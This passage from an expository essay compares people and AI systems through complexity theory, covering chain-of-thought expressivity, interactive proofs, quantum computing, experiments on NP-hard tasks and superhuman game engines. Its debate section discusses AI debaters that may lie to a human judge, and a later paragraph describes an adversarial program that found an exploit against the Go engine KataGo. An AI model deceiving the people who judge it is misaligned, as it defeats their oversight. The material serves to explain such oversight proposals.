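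Merrill and colleagues found the same structure in more useful tasks, such as following a program that swaps the values of variables or a list of chess moves that gives only each move's starting and finishing squares. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following identical objects as they change places in a video is NC¹-complete too.

All this depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹. Nobody has proved this, or even that TC⁰ differs from P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta described as an open question in August 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of AI-written theorems from October, includes a proof that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory, but no proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

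For a weaker model, the gap is a theorem. Real systems store each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the input is. On that assumption, one-pass transformers lie in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot solve even the light-switch problem at every length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that transformers with fixed precision can solve it if they write intermediate steps, because T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates. (The lists of numbers in these transformers do get slightly longer as the input grows.)

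### Writing out the steps

A language model can write text before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. It adds each token it produces to its input and runs again. For the five balls, the model can write down the new order after every swap. Each pass then only has to apply the next swap to the latest order, which takes a few layers no matter how many swaps there are.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the expressive power a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on how much it writes. The table combines its results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

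| Tokens written before answering an input of length n | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can solve, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can solve |

The model solves any problem in P by simulating a Turing machine. Each token records one step of the machine: the symbol it wrote, the direction it moved and its new state. The model has no tape, so it has to compute which symbol the head is now reading. It adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and retrieves the symbol written at that step. Attention can do both the addition and the lookup. An ordinary computer can run the model for polynomially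 many tokens in polynomial time, so the model can't solve anything outside P with that many tokens.

Writing out intermediate steps can make up for a transformer's lack of layers. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a task that a single-layer transformer can solve this way, but that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve without intermediate steps if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

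*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the limit applies to every transformer, however it was trained. If someone replaces a model's chain of thought with filler, the final answer depends on only a fixed number of passes, so the model is back in TC⁰. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, its accuracy on long sequences in a version of the shuffling task with 60 possible orders should then fall to about one in 60, the same as guessing. Small transformers that He and colleagues trained behaved this way. A model with the same weights can therefore reach a larger class when it can write a chain of thought than when it can't.

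### Blank tokens, loops and the number of steps

The benefit of written steps could come from their content or just from the extra room they provide. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, isolated the effect of extra room by adding blank tokens to the input. With polynomially many blanks, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. The blanks let a transformer do more work in parallel at each stage, but they don't add stages. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that such results hold for several types of attention and for models of different widths.

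A looped transformer adds stages by running the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs, and it doesn't have to write anything. About log n repetitions are enough to track five balls, since the model can use the pairing method. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of repetitions grows as (log n)ᵈ, looped transformers with blanks solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class for circuits of that depth. Together, these classes make up NC, the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in a number of rounds bounded by a fixed power of log n.

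According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looped transformers can match any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of iterations. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) mentions a possible exception in approximate counting and sampling, where chains with random choices can have an advantage. In the deterministic case, at least, the model needs a growing number of steps that each use the result of the one before, but the steps don't have to be in words.

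Most theorists expect NC to be smaller than P, which would mean that no practical amount of parallel hardware can greatly shorten some polynomial-time computations. One of the hardest problems in P is computing the output of a large circuit, where each gate may need the output of the one before it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decisions also contain steps that have to happen in order. If so, this would limit Bostrom's collective superintelligence. A million copies of a mind could divide up a large search, but they might finish a long chain of dependent steps hardly any sooner than one copy.

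In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated how much a model has to write when its attention selects a single position instead of averaging over many. According to the summary in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), such models need a number of written steps at least proportional to the length of the input for multiplication, finding a median and the light-switch problem. A thousand presses of the switch would require on the order of a thousand steps. But a transformer that can average over all positions can in principle solve the light-switch problem in one pass, so the classification depends on details of the model that have little to do with intelligence.

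### A person with and without paper

A person without paper can still follow a slow shell game, because the brain keeps a record of the current order and updates it after each swap. A transformer that answers in one pass, without writing anything down, is more like someone who has to answer after a single glance at a list of a thousand swaps.

An idealised person without paper is a finite automaton. They can track five balls through any number of swaps, but they can't check whether a row of opening brackets is followed by equally many closing brackets once the rows are long enough. A transformer modelled as a TC⁰ circuit can check the brackets, because it only has to compare two counts. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, it can't track the balls, so neither class contains the other. Given polynomial time and something to write on, both the person and the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

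The limit on depth does come from the model's own design, but anyone can remove it by letting the model write, much as paper removes the limit on a person's memory. The limit also doesn't help explain superintelligence, because it makes the model weaker than a person at some tasks. A one-pass model could know more chemistry than any chemist and still lose track of the cups before a patient child did.

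Reaching P also does not make a model intelligent. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for each problem in P, but training may not find them. A transformer can imitate a universal machine, so a single set of weights could run any program placed in its input. That model would be in the same class as the best AI systems, but people would have to supply all the programs.

### A weak judge and a powerful prover

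A person with paper is still limited to problems in P, but may be able to solve harder ones by questioning a more powerful mind, even one that is willing to lie. In an interactive proof, a verifier limited to polynomial time questions a prover of unlimited power. The verifier can choose questions at random so that the prover can't predict them. An honest prover should always be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover should have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that the problems solvable in this way are exactly those in PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. Theorists write the result as IP = PSPACE.

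Counting the solutions to a formula shows how the method works. Three of the four possible assignments satisfy the formula "a or b". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression a + b − ab equals 1 when the formula holds and 0 when it doesn't, so its sum over the four assignments is 3. The verifier can confirm this total without adding up all the cases.

1. The prover claims that the total is 3 and sends the formula a + 1 as the sum of the expression over both values of b. The verifier checks that the formula's values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3.
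2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 5, where the prover's formula gives 6. The prover now sends 5 − 4b as the value of the original expression when a = 5. Its values at b = 0 and b = 1, which are 5 and 1, add up to 6 as they should.
3. The verifier picks a random number for b, say 7, where the new formula gives −23. The original expression gives 5 + 7 − 35, which is also −23, so the verifier accepts.

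A prover who claimed a total of 4 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 2a + 1, whose values add up to 4. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and the line for 2a + 1 meets the true line only at a = 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover has to defend another false value in the next step. If the verifier's choice there also doesn't favor the prover, the verifier detects the false claim in the final check.

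With 100 variables and 400 conditions, there are about 10³⁰ assignments, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds. If the verifier chooses from more than 10³¹ numbers each time, a false claim goes undetected with probability less than 1 in 10²⁶. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime to keep the numbers from growing too long. Shamir extended the method to claims that alternate between "for some" and "for every", as claims about winning strategies do.

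A person following this procedure could learn how many solutions exist even if they couldn't count them without help. They would be certain of the answer without understanding much about it, as with a long machine-written proof.

What the verifier can learn is limited, because a machine with polynomial memory could work out the prover's best replies. A quantum computer would not raise that limit. Theorists already knew that quantum interactive proofs reach exactly PSPACE, and Aaronson reports that Yupan Liu proved in November 2026 that two messages are enough to reach it.

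### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and that a person decide which one is right. In their theoretical model, the person is a polynomial-time algorithm and the debaters play perfectly. This judge can check one side's evidence for a "yes" to any question in NP, and can settle any question in PSPACE after hearing both sides take enough turns.

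For example, in the game with the shared van and one-way roads, suppose one debater claims that the first player can force a win on a map of 60 cities, and the other denies it. The judge can't examine every line of play, but the debaters can play the game, with the one who made the claim moving first. Whichever debater is right can win by playing perfectly. The game lasts at most 60 moves, and the judge only has to check that each one follows a road to a new city.

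The difference between the two minds in this model is an assumption. Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ, and no known physical device could solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. A real debater might defend the true claim but fail to find the winning move on a large map, and the judge would then reach the wrong answer. The model also assumes that the person judges simple steps reliably.

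Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras changed the first of these assumptions in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest one can use exponentially more. But the protocols cover fewer questions, only those that can be answered in a polynomial number of steps, including steps that call for human judgement. In a simple version, one debater writes out the steps, the other points to one it considers wrong, and the person checks that step. If the work has a million steps and a person needs a minute for each, doing all of it would take nearly two years without sleep, while judging the debate might take a few minutes.

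Both minds now work in polynomial time, so the person could eventually do everything the honest debater does. The gap between them had changed from a difference in kind in 2018, on the polynomial reading, to a difference in degree by 2023. The researchers had changed the model because unlimited debaters were too far from anything engineers could build, not because anyone had discovered something new about people or AI systems.

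### Quantum computers

Quantum computers offer a better reason to expect a difference of class, because this one comes from physics. BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-in-three chance of error. Repeated runs can make that chance as small as desired. BQP contains P and is contained in PSPACE.

Describing the state of 50 quantum bits generally takes about 10¹⁵ numbers, and each extra bit doubles that. But a measurement reveals only one outcome, so a quantum computer can't just try every solution and read out the right one. Its program has to make the contributions of wrong answers cancel out, which is possible only for some problems.

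A quantum computer can factor large numbers efficiently because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders, which are 7, 4, 13 and 1 before they repeat. The pattern has length four, so one takes the remainder halfway through, which is 4. The numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long to write out, but Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer can find its length in polynomial time. An ordinary computer can then do the rest.

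The advantage is usually much smaller when there is no such pattern. For exhaustive search, a quantum computer needs roughly the square root of the usual number of attempts. The fast mind that could search every combination of 44 yes-or-no choices in a year could handle nearly 90 choices with quantum steps at the same speed, but its search time would still grow exponentially with the number of choices.

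*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a theorem that rules out one kind of larger quantum gain. The startup Physical Superintelligence obtained the proof using an internal Claude model. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about an enormous string of random bits. It guarantees that while the answer is still uncertain, some single bit noticeably influences it. An ordinary program can therefore read the most influential bit, then the most influential of the rest, and continue until the unread bits hardly matter. For most strings, this takes at most polynomially more readings than the quantum program needs. The theorem doesn't affect the simulation of molecules or Shor's method, which relies on a pattern that is far from random.

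Nobody has proved that BQP is larger than P, and a proof would also show that P differs from PSPACE. If BQP is larger, the advantage comes from the equipment, since a person who owns a quantum computer can enter a number, receive its factors and check them by multiplication. Some other quantum answers have no such quick check, but Urmila Mahadev showed in 2018 that an ordinary computer can still verify them by exchanging messages with the quantum computer, if a certain lattice problem is hard for quantum computers. A quantum algorithm from November 2026 makes some related lattice problems easier.

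There is no good evidence that the brain is a quantum computer, and today's AI systems run on ordinary chips. If BQP is larger than P, a superintelligence confined to such chips could efficiently solve a smaller class of problems than a person of average ability with a large quantum computer. If the superintelligence also had a quantum computer, both would be in the same class.

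## Experiments on people and AI systems with problems of known hardness

Complexity classes are defined over inputs of any size, but experimenters have to stop at some size, usually a few dozen cities or variables. Their experiments measure accuracy and time, not complexity classes. They can still show whether people and AI systems find the same instances hard, and how quickly each group's performance declines as the instances grow.

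### Two ways to beat a baseline

Suppose a program's running time doubles with each extra yes-or-no choice, though some instances take much longer than others of the same size. With a fixed time limit, the program's accuracy declines gradually as the number of choices, n, grows. The table uses invented numbers to compare this baseline with two better solvers.

| Accuracy at size n | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
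|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Solver A | 100% | 99% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Solver B | 96% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

Solver A's curve is the baseline's moved 20 places to the right. It could be the same program on a computer about a million (2²⁰) times faster. Solver B's curve falls more slowly, and running the baseline's program faster could not produce that change. B does about as much work at size n as the baseline does at size n/2, so its running time grows as 2^(n/2). A and B would score the same on a test at size 40, but A would score higher at size 30 and B would score higher at size 50.

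B's curve is weak evidence of slower growth but not of a different class, since 2^(n/2) is still exponential. The curve may not even reflect slower growth. If the baseline's running time grew as n² instead, a computer only four times as fast could handle problems twice as large, which would produce exactly B's curve.

Measurements over a finite range of problem sizes cannot establish a complexity class, either. For example, one method might need n³ steps for n cities, while another needs the same number at 40 cities but its step count grows by 6.3 per cent with each additional city. Their running times would differ by no more than 7 per cent between 40 and 60 cities, but at 1,000 cities the second method would take over 10²¹ times as long.

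Accuracy can also fall because of slips unrelated to search. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models from one family, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on simple tasks such as adding up to 500 numbers. Accuracy decayed roughly exponentially towards a floor as the lists got longer. On addition, the smallest model had lost about 63 per cent of its advantage over that floor when the list reached 26 numbers, and the largest when it reached 364.

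The largest model's curve is therefore about fourteen times more stretched out, like an extreme version of Solver B's. But adding n numbers takes about n steps for any model, and the rate at which the models' text grew with n did not change systematically with model size. The larger models were more reliable at a task that all of them could do in polynomial time.

### Travelling salesman tours drawn by hand

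In 1996, James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod asked people to draw short tours through 10 or 20 points. Most of the tours were close to the best known ones. MacGregor and Ormerod argued that difficulty depended mainly on the number of points inside the outer boundary. The shortest tour in a plane never crosses itself, so it visits the boundary points in their order around the edge, and the difficult part is fitting in the interior points.

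Matthew Dry and colleagues extended the range to 120 points in 2006. According to *Planning Your Route*, a study of how people choose where to start a tour, their participants' average time grew linearly or nearly linearly with the number of points. The study also describes earlier work by Graham and colleagues, who found that time grew linearly and that the excess over the shortest possible tour length grew only very slowly. *Vaximap*, a paper on software for planning home vaccination rounds, cites a review by Dry that puts the average excess at under 5 per cent for up to 25 stops.

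Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study so far, *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search*. They collected more than 20 million tours of 150,000 maps from 1,107 people, who played an online game on their own devices.

| Cities | Possible tours | Average excess over the shortest tour | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 6.2% | 3.5 seconds |
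| 12 | 20 million | 7.2% | 4.3 seconds |
| 15 | 44 billion | 8.4% | 5.3 seconds |
| 19 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 9.8% | 6.7 seconds |
| 24 | 1.3 × 10²² | 11.0% | 8.7 seconds |

People took about 0.35 seconds per city at every size, while the number of possible tours increased by a factor of about 10¹⁷. They were finding fairly good tours, which is easier than finding the shortest one, and the share of people who found the shortest tour fell almost to zero at 24 cities. The results therefore don't show that people solve the travelling salesman problem in linear time. Some of the linear growth also comes from having to tap every city. Polynomial-time algorithms can also find good tours in the plane, so these results give no reason to think that people can solve problems that such algorithms cannot.

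The excess is larger than in Dry's review, perhaps because the game encouraged speed. Players earned credit for finishing blocks of 40 maps, received no feedback on tour length and had two seconds per city. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) gave 28 people feedback on the length of their tours and as many attempts as they liked, and the tours improved.

Having more people attempt the same problem also helps. Yan and colleagues had about 139 human tours for each map, and at 24 cities the shortest of these was on average only 0.3 per cent longer than the optimum. A crowd that keeps its best tour therefore does much better than a typical member, which is a modest version of Bostrom's collective superintelligence. But this gain comes from a fixed number of attempts, and the results do not show how large a crowd would have to be to do as well at 200 cities.

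### Packing a knapsack

In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Finding that set is NP-hard. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight instances each, with two attempts at each instance and four minutes per attempt.

Participants found the best set in 37.4 per cent of attempts, but the sets they submitted were worth 97.4 per cent of the maximum on average. Filling the bag at random would have achieved 85.3 per cent. People tried about 14 different sets per attempt, out of an average of 1,381 ways to fill the bag. If they had picked those sets at random, they would have found the best one only about 10 per cent of the time.

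Murawski and Bossaerts then asked which measures of difficulty predicted success. A greedy method adds items in order of value per kilogram until nothing else fits. Suppose a bag holds 10 kilograms, and the choices are one 6-kilogram item worth 13 and two 5-kilogram items worth 10 each. The greedy method takes the 6-kilogram item, which has the highest value per kilogram, and then has no room for another, so it ends with 13 instead of 20. If someone puts one of the 5-kilogram items in first, the greedy method adds the other and reaches 20.

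Sahni-k, named after the algorithm's inventor, Sartaj Sahni, is the number of items that someone has to place in this way before the greedy method succeeds. It is 1 in this example. People succeeded less often when Sahni-k was higher and when there were more items. A measure based on dynamic programming, which builds a table of partial results as Bellman–Held–Karp does, did not predict their success. Such a table is too large for human working memory, which could explain this result, but eight instances are too few to separate the possible explanations with much confidence.

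The two measures of performance also ranked the instances in opposite orders. The submitted sets were closest to the maximum value on the instances where the fewest people found the best set, with a correlation of 0.84 between difficulty and value. When an instance has many sets with values close to the maximum, the best set can be hard to find even though a good one is easy to find.

### Why some instances are harder than others of the same size

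Experimenters can vary the difficulty of random 3-SAT instances while keeping the number of variables fixed. A condition on three variables fails for only one of the eight combinations of their values. Each random condition therefore eliminates an eighth of the remaining assignments on average, so an instance with n variables and m conditions has an average of 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions.

The average number of solutions drops below one at about 5.2 conditions per variable. A few instances with a great many solutions raise this average, so most instances become unsolvable at a lower ratio. When there are many variables, the switch from solvable to unsolvable instances comes at about 4.27 conditions per variable. Researchers call this switch a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

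Instances near the transition tend to be the hardest. With few conditions, many choices lead to a solution. With many conditions, contradictions appear after a few choices, so a program can rule out large groups of assignments at once. Near the transition, there are few or no solutions, and a wrong choice may not cause a contradiction until much later.

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested whether people find the same instances hard. The researchers turned 3-SAT into a puzzle in which each condition is a light bulb with three switches, and players decide whether all the bulbs can be on at once. Every instance had five variables and about 10, 24 or 35 conditions, which leaves an average of 8.4, 1.3 or 0.3 solutions. With five variables, the transition is at 4.8 conditions per variable. A second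 group decided whether there was a route through 20 cities no longer than a given limit. Franco and colleagues compared both groups with people who had done a similar yes-or-no knapsack task with six items in an earlier study.

Average accuracy was 87 per cent for 3-SAT, 85 per cent for the routes and 83 per cent for the knapsacks. In all three tasks, people were less accurate near the transition. They also spent more time there, about 16 seconds more per 3-SAT instance and 5 seconds more per route.

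A second measure of difficulty is how far an instance is from the borderline between yes and no. If the question is whether there is a route of at most 1,000 kilometres, it is hard when the shortest route is 990 or 1,010 kilometres and easy when it is 700. Distance from the borderline explained 74 per cent of the variation in accuracy between route instances, 47 per cent for knapsacks and 17 per cent for 3-SAT. Calculating it requires finding the best solution, so the measure can explain difficulty but cannot predict it without that work.

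All three tasks are NP-complete, and the size was fixed within each task, so neither complexity class nor size could explain the differences that Franco and colleagues measured between instances of the same task. The same features that slow down computer algorithms explained a good part of these differences, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the instance itself, regardless of what kind of mind attempts it.

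### Language models and 3-SAT

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They generated about 5,000 random formulas and presented many of them as restaurant orders that had to satisfy every diner. The four models not specially trained to reason at length, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on easy instances but got only about 10 per cent right near the transition. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, did better near the transition than the others did on easy instances. In its written reasoning, it often tried a value, found a contradiction and went back, as a search program would.

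None of these formulas had more than ten variables, so trying all 1,024 assignments would have solved any of them. The models therefore failed near the transition because they were bad at carrying out a small search, not because they lacked computing power in a way that NP-completeness might explain.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 formulas. Many of the models scored well by calling almost every formula satisfiable. Zhang and colleagues therefore built pairs of nearly identical formulas, only one of which had a solution, and gave credit only if a model was right about both, so a model that always answered "satisfiable" would score zero. Even the best models performed poorly on 3-SAT above about 25 variables. Several reasoning models remained very accurate beyond 50 variables on 2-SAT, in which each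 condition mentions at most two variables and which can be solved in polynomial time.

At these sizes 3-SAT is easy for the right program, since an ordinary SAT program checked all the answers, including those for formulas with 75 variables. So although the difference between the models' results on 2-SAT and 3-SAT resembles the boundary between P and NP-complete problems, it shows only that the models had a reliable procedure for 2-SAT and lacked, or could not carry out, an equally reliable one for 3-SAT.

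A sharper test varies the difficulty for a solver while keeping the number of conditions per variable almost constant. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) did this with two families of unsatisfiable formulas, one of which caused a standard solver up to 51 times as many conflicts as the other. If language models found the same formulas hard, they should have done better on the easier family. Llama 3.3 scored 20 percentage points higher on that family and Mistral Large 3 scored 17 points higher, but Llama 4 scored 32 points lower. The average difference was close to zero.

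Verma also tested pigeonhole formulas, which state that each pigeon has its own hole even though there are more pigeons than holes. Llama 3.3 recognised all of them as unsatisfiable in their usual form. After Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the conditions, which doesn't affect whether a formula can be satisfied, Llama's accuracy fell to about 7 per cent. None of the three models was among the strongest of 2026, and a correct yes-or-no answer can come from faulty reasoning. Still, the models' accuracy varied with how a formula was written at least as much as with how hard it was for a solver.

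### Benchmarks graded by complexity class

*NPHardEval* (2023) was an early attempt to test language models by complexity class, with tasks in P, NP-complete tasks and NP-hard ones. Every model did worse on harder classes, with the largest drop at the NP-hard level. Those models are now outdated. The tasks also differ in many ways besides their class, a design problem that using better models doesn't fix.

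*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) reports that, within one type of reasoning, accuracy generally fell as the time complexity of the task rose. But the type of reasoning often affected accuracy more than time complexity did. One model had a perfect score on an NP-hard task that involved listing possibilities, but scored only 0.62 on a task that has a linear-time method.

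In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) paired each NP-complete problem with a close relative in P. In one pair, the task is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured so that no linked points match. This is NP-complete with three colours and takes linear time with two. They used twelve pairs, with 2,114 versions of the problems in unfamiliar wording. The models had to write a program that passed every test within a time limit.

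All twelve models did worse on the NP-complete problems than on the others, averaging 35.4 per cent against 63.8 per cent. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 68.4 against 94.4 per cent, though OpenAI had stronger models by the time the study appeared. Running time seems not to have been the main obstacle. Raising the limit from one second to ten increased average accuracy on the NP-complete problems only from 28.5 to 31.9 per cent. Of the failures on those problems, 44.1 per cent were crashes, 33.2 per cent were wrong answers and only 22.7 per cent were programs that ran out of time.

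The gap therefore mostly measures how hard it is to write a correct program. Exact methods for NP-complete problems are often more complicated, and the textbooks that models learn from may cover them less well. Familiarity had a large effect on its own, since the new wording lowered average accuracy on the problems in P from 86.0 to 56.4 per cent without changing the correct answers.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

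The best-known study of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made larger, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy was high for small puzzles but collapsed to zero as they grew. The collapse happened at about the same size even when the prompt included the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

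The first objection was that long answers exceed the models' output limits. The shortest solution for N discs has 2ᴺ − 1 moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) first assumed five tokens per move, then corrected this to ten. At ten tokens per move, 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens, which fits within a 64,000-token limit, but 13 discs need about 82,000. The limit therefore doesn't explain the collapse at around ten discs, unless the model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step. In that case, even seven discs would need about 81,000 tokens.

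The length of the answer to the Tower of Hanoi grows exponentially with the number of discs, but each move is easy to choose, so the puzzle tests whether a model can follow a simple rule many times without a mistake. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models such a rule and asked for the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, in a pattern consistent with small random errors accumulating. If a model had a 0.5 per cent chance of error on each move, it would complete the 127 moves for seven discs 53 per cent of the time, but the 1,023 moves for ten discs only 0.6 per cent of the time, although its ability would be the same in both cases.

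The second objection was more damaging to the results on one puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three with six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with that boat for more than five pairs, so the models could not have succeeded. On solvable versions, the models succeeded with over a hundred pairs. The same paper found that they still had difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which limits on output could not fully explain.

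Shojaee and colleagues answered that most models had already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. This is a fair defence of their finding that the models were unreliable, but it undermines the number of pairs as a measure of difficulty. Any number of pairs can cross in a boat for four by repeating a simple pattern, while three pairs with a boat for two need careful planning.

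### Flatter curves and better tools

Some later models lose much less accuracy as problems get longer. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect on the longest of 200 proof problems, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 also did fairly well, while most of the others fell below 40 per cent. The paper suggests that the best models have a "qualitatively more scalable reasoning architecture". That may be true, but Solver A, which has the same growth rate as the baseline, also has nearly flat accuracy between sizes 10 and 30. If a model is still close to 100 per cent, it has to be tested on larger problems to tell whether its accuracy declines more slowly or only starts to decline later.

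Models make far fewer errors when they write out their reasoning, as expected from the theory of one-pass transformers. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested models on a problem that requires following chains of equivalences. At n = 144, the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 had a maximum error rate above 90 per cent, while the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 stayed below 1 per cent.

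Tools can matter just as much. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models the first part of a hidden formula and enough data to work out the next term in polynomial time. Without tools, the models found the next term less often as the known part of the formula got longer, and the smaller models' success collapsed sooner than that of the strongest ones. When the models could write and run code, their success did not collapse in this way. The problem stayed in the same complexity class, and the underlying model did not need to become more intelligent to solve it. A person would presumably improve in a similar way with a laptop.

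### People and machines on the same instances

Some studies compare how much effort people and machines spend on the same questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people's response times with the number of tokens that reasoning models wrote when asked for the best explanation of some facts. The two correlated even after controlling for question length, and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the correlation was very unlikely to be due to chance. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that giving a model a larger reasoning budget does not change how closely its effort matches people's, and warns that token counts are a crude measure of computation. People and models could also show similar relative effort across questions while differing enormously in speed, and these questions had no known complexity class.

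Yan and colleagues made the most direct comparison of people and programs on an NP-hard problem. They ran several programs on maps that people had solved, and scored the programs mainly on how closely their tours resembled human ones. The nearest-neighbour rule, which always goes to the closest unvisited city, produced tours that resembled human ones less than a randomly chosen person's tour did. A neural network produced much more human-like tours after it was trained on shortest tours, trained to shorten its own, and then set to pick the best of 100 attempts.

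Concorde, the exact program, found the shortest tour for every map, so its accuracy stayed perfect from 10 cities to 24, while people's tours got steadily worse. But Concorde's running time is exponential on some families of maps, and people's time grew only linearly, so the accuracy curves don't show that Concorde's method scales better. Concorde has found provably shortest tours for up to 85,900 cities, whereas the largest human tours in *PathGame*, a collection of 16,053 from an online game, had 196 points. None of these studies gave people and reasoning models the same NP-complete instances over a wide range of sizes with the same tools, so there is not yet enough data to even guess at how their growth rates differ.

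## The record of machines that outperform humans

Outside the laboratory, machines already beat people at many tasks whose computational complexity is well studied. These contests were not controlled experiments, and machines and people rarely had the same time, tools or money. But the gaps in performance are far larger than in the laboratory experiments, and it is often possible to check whether the machine used a method that needs less additional computation as problems grow, or got further with a method people already knew.

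### Chess and Go

Chess and Go on n × n boards are both among the hardest problems in EXPTIME. J. M. Robson proved this for Go under the Japanese rules in 1983. Both results rely on games that can last exponentially many moves. If a version of chess's fifty-move rule kept the length of every game below a fixed power of n, a machine could search all lines of play with polynomial memory. The problem would then be in PSPACE, though the game would be hardly any easier for human players.

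People and engines actually meet on boards of fixed size, where big-O notation can't separate them. Elo ratings can. If a player's opponent is rated D points higher, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. The strongest engines are rated roughly 3,650 on the lists that rank them against one another. Under the Elo formula, this gap of 768 points means Carlsen at his peak would score about 1.2 points from 100 games. This is only a rough guide, because engines now play almost entirely against other engines and the two rating scales have diverged. By this measure, the best engines are about as far ahead of Carlsen at his peak as he was ahead of a strong club player rated 2,114.

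Faster hardware explains only part of that lead. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and it won by a single point over six games. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second. It was much better than Deep Blue at judging positions and choosing which moves to examine. This improvement is closer to what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence than to speed superintelligence, and it required no change of complexity class.

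Go engines overtook people later. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. Yet in 2023 researchers trained a program to search for weaknesses in KataGo, an even stronger engine, and it found a way to make KataGo lose a large group of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without computer help during play. A rating averages over ordinary games, so it can hide positions in which a superhuman player fails badly.

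### The RSA records

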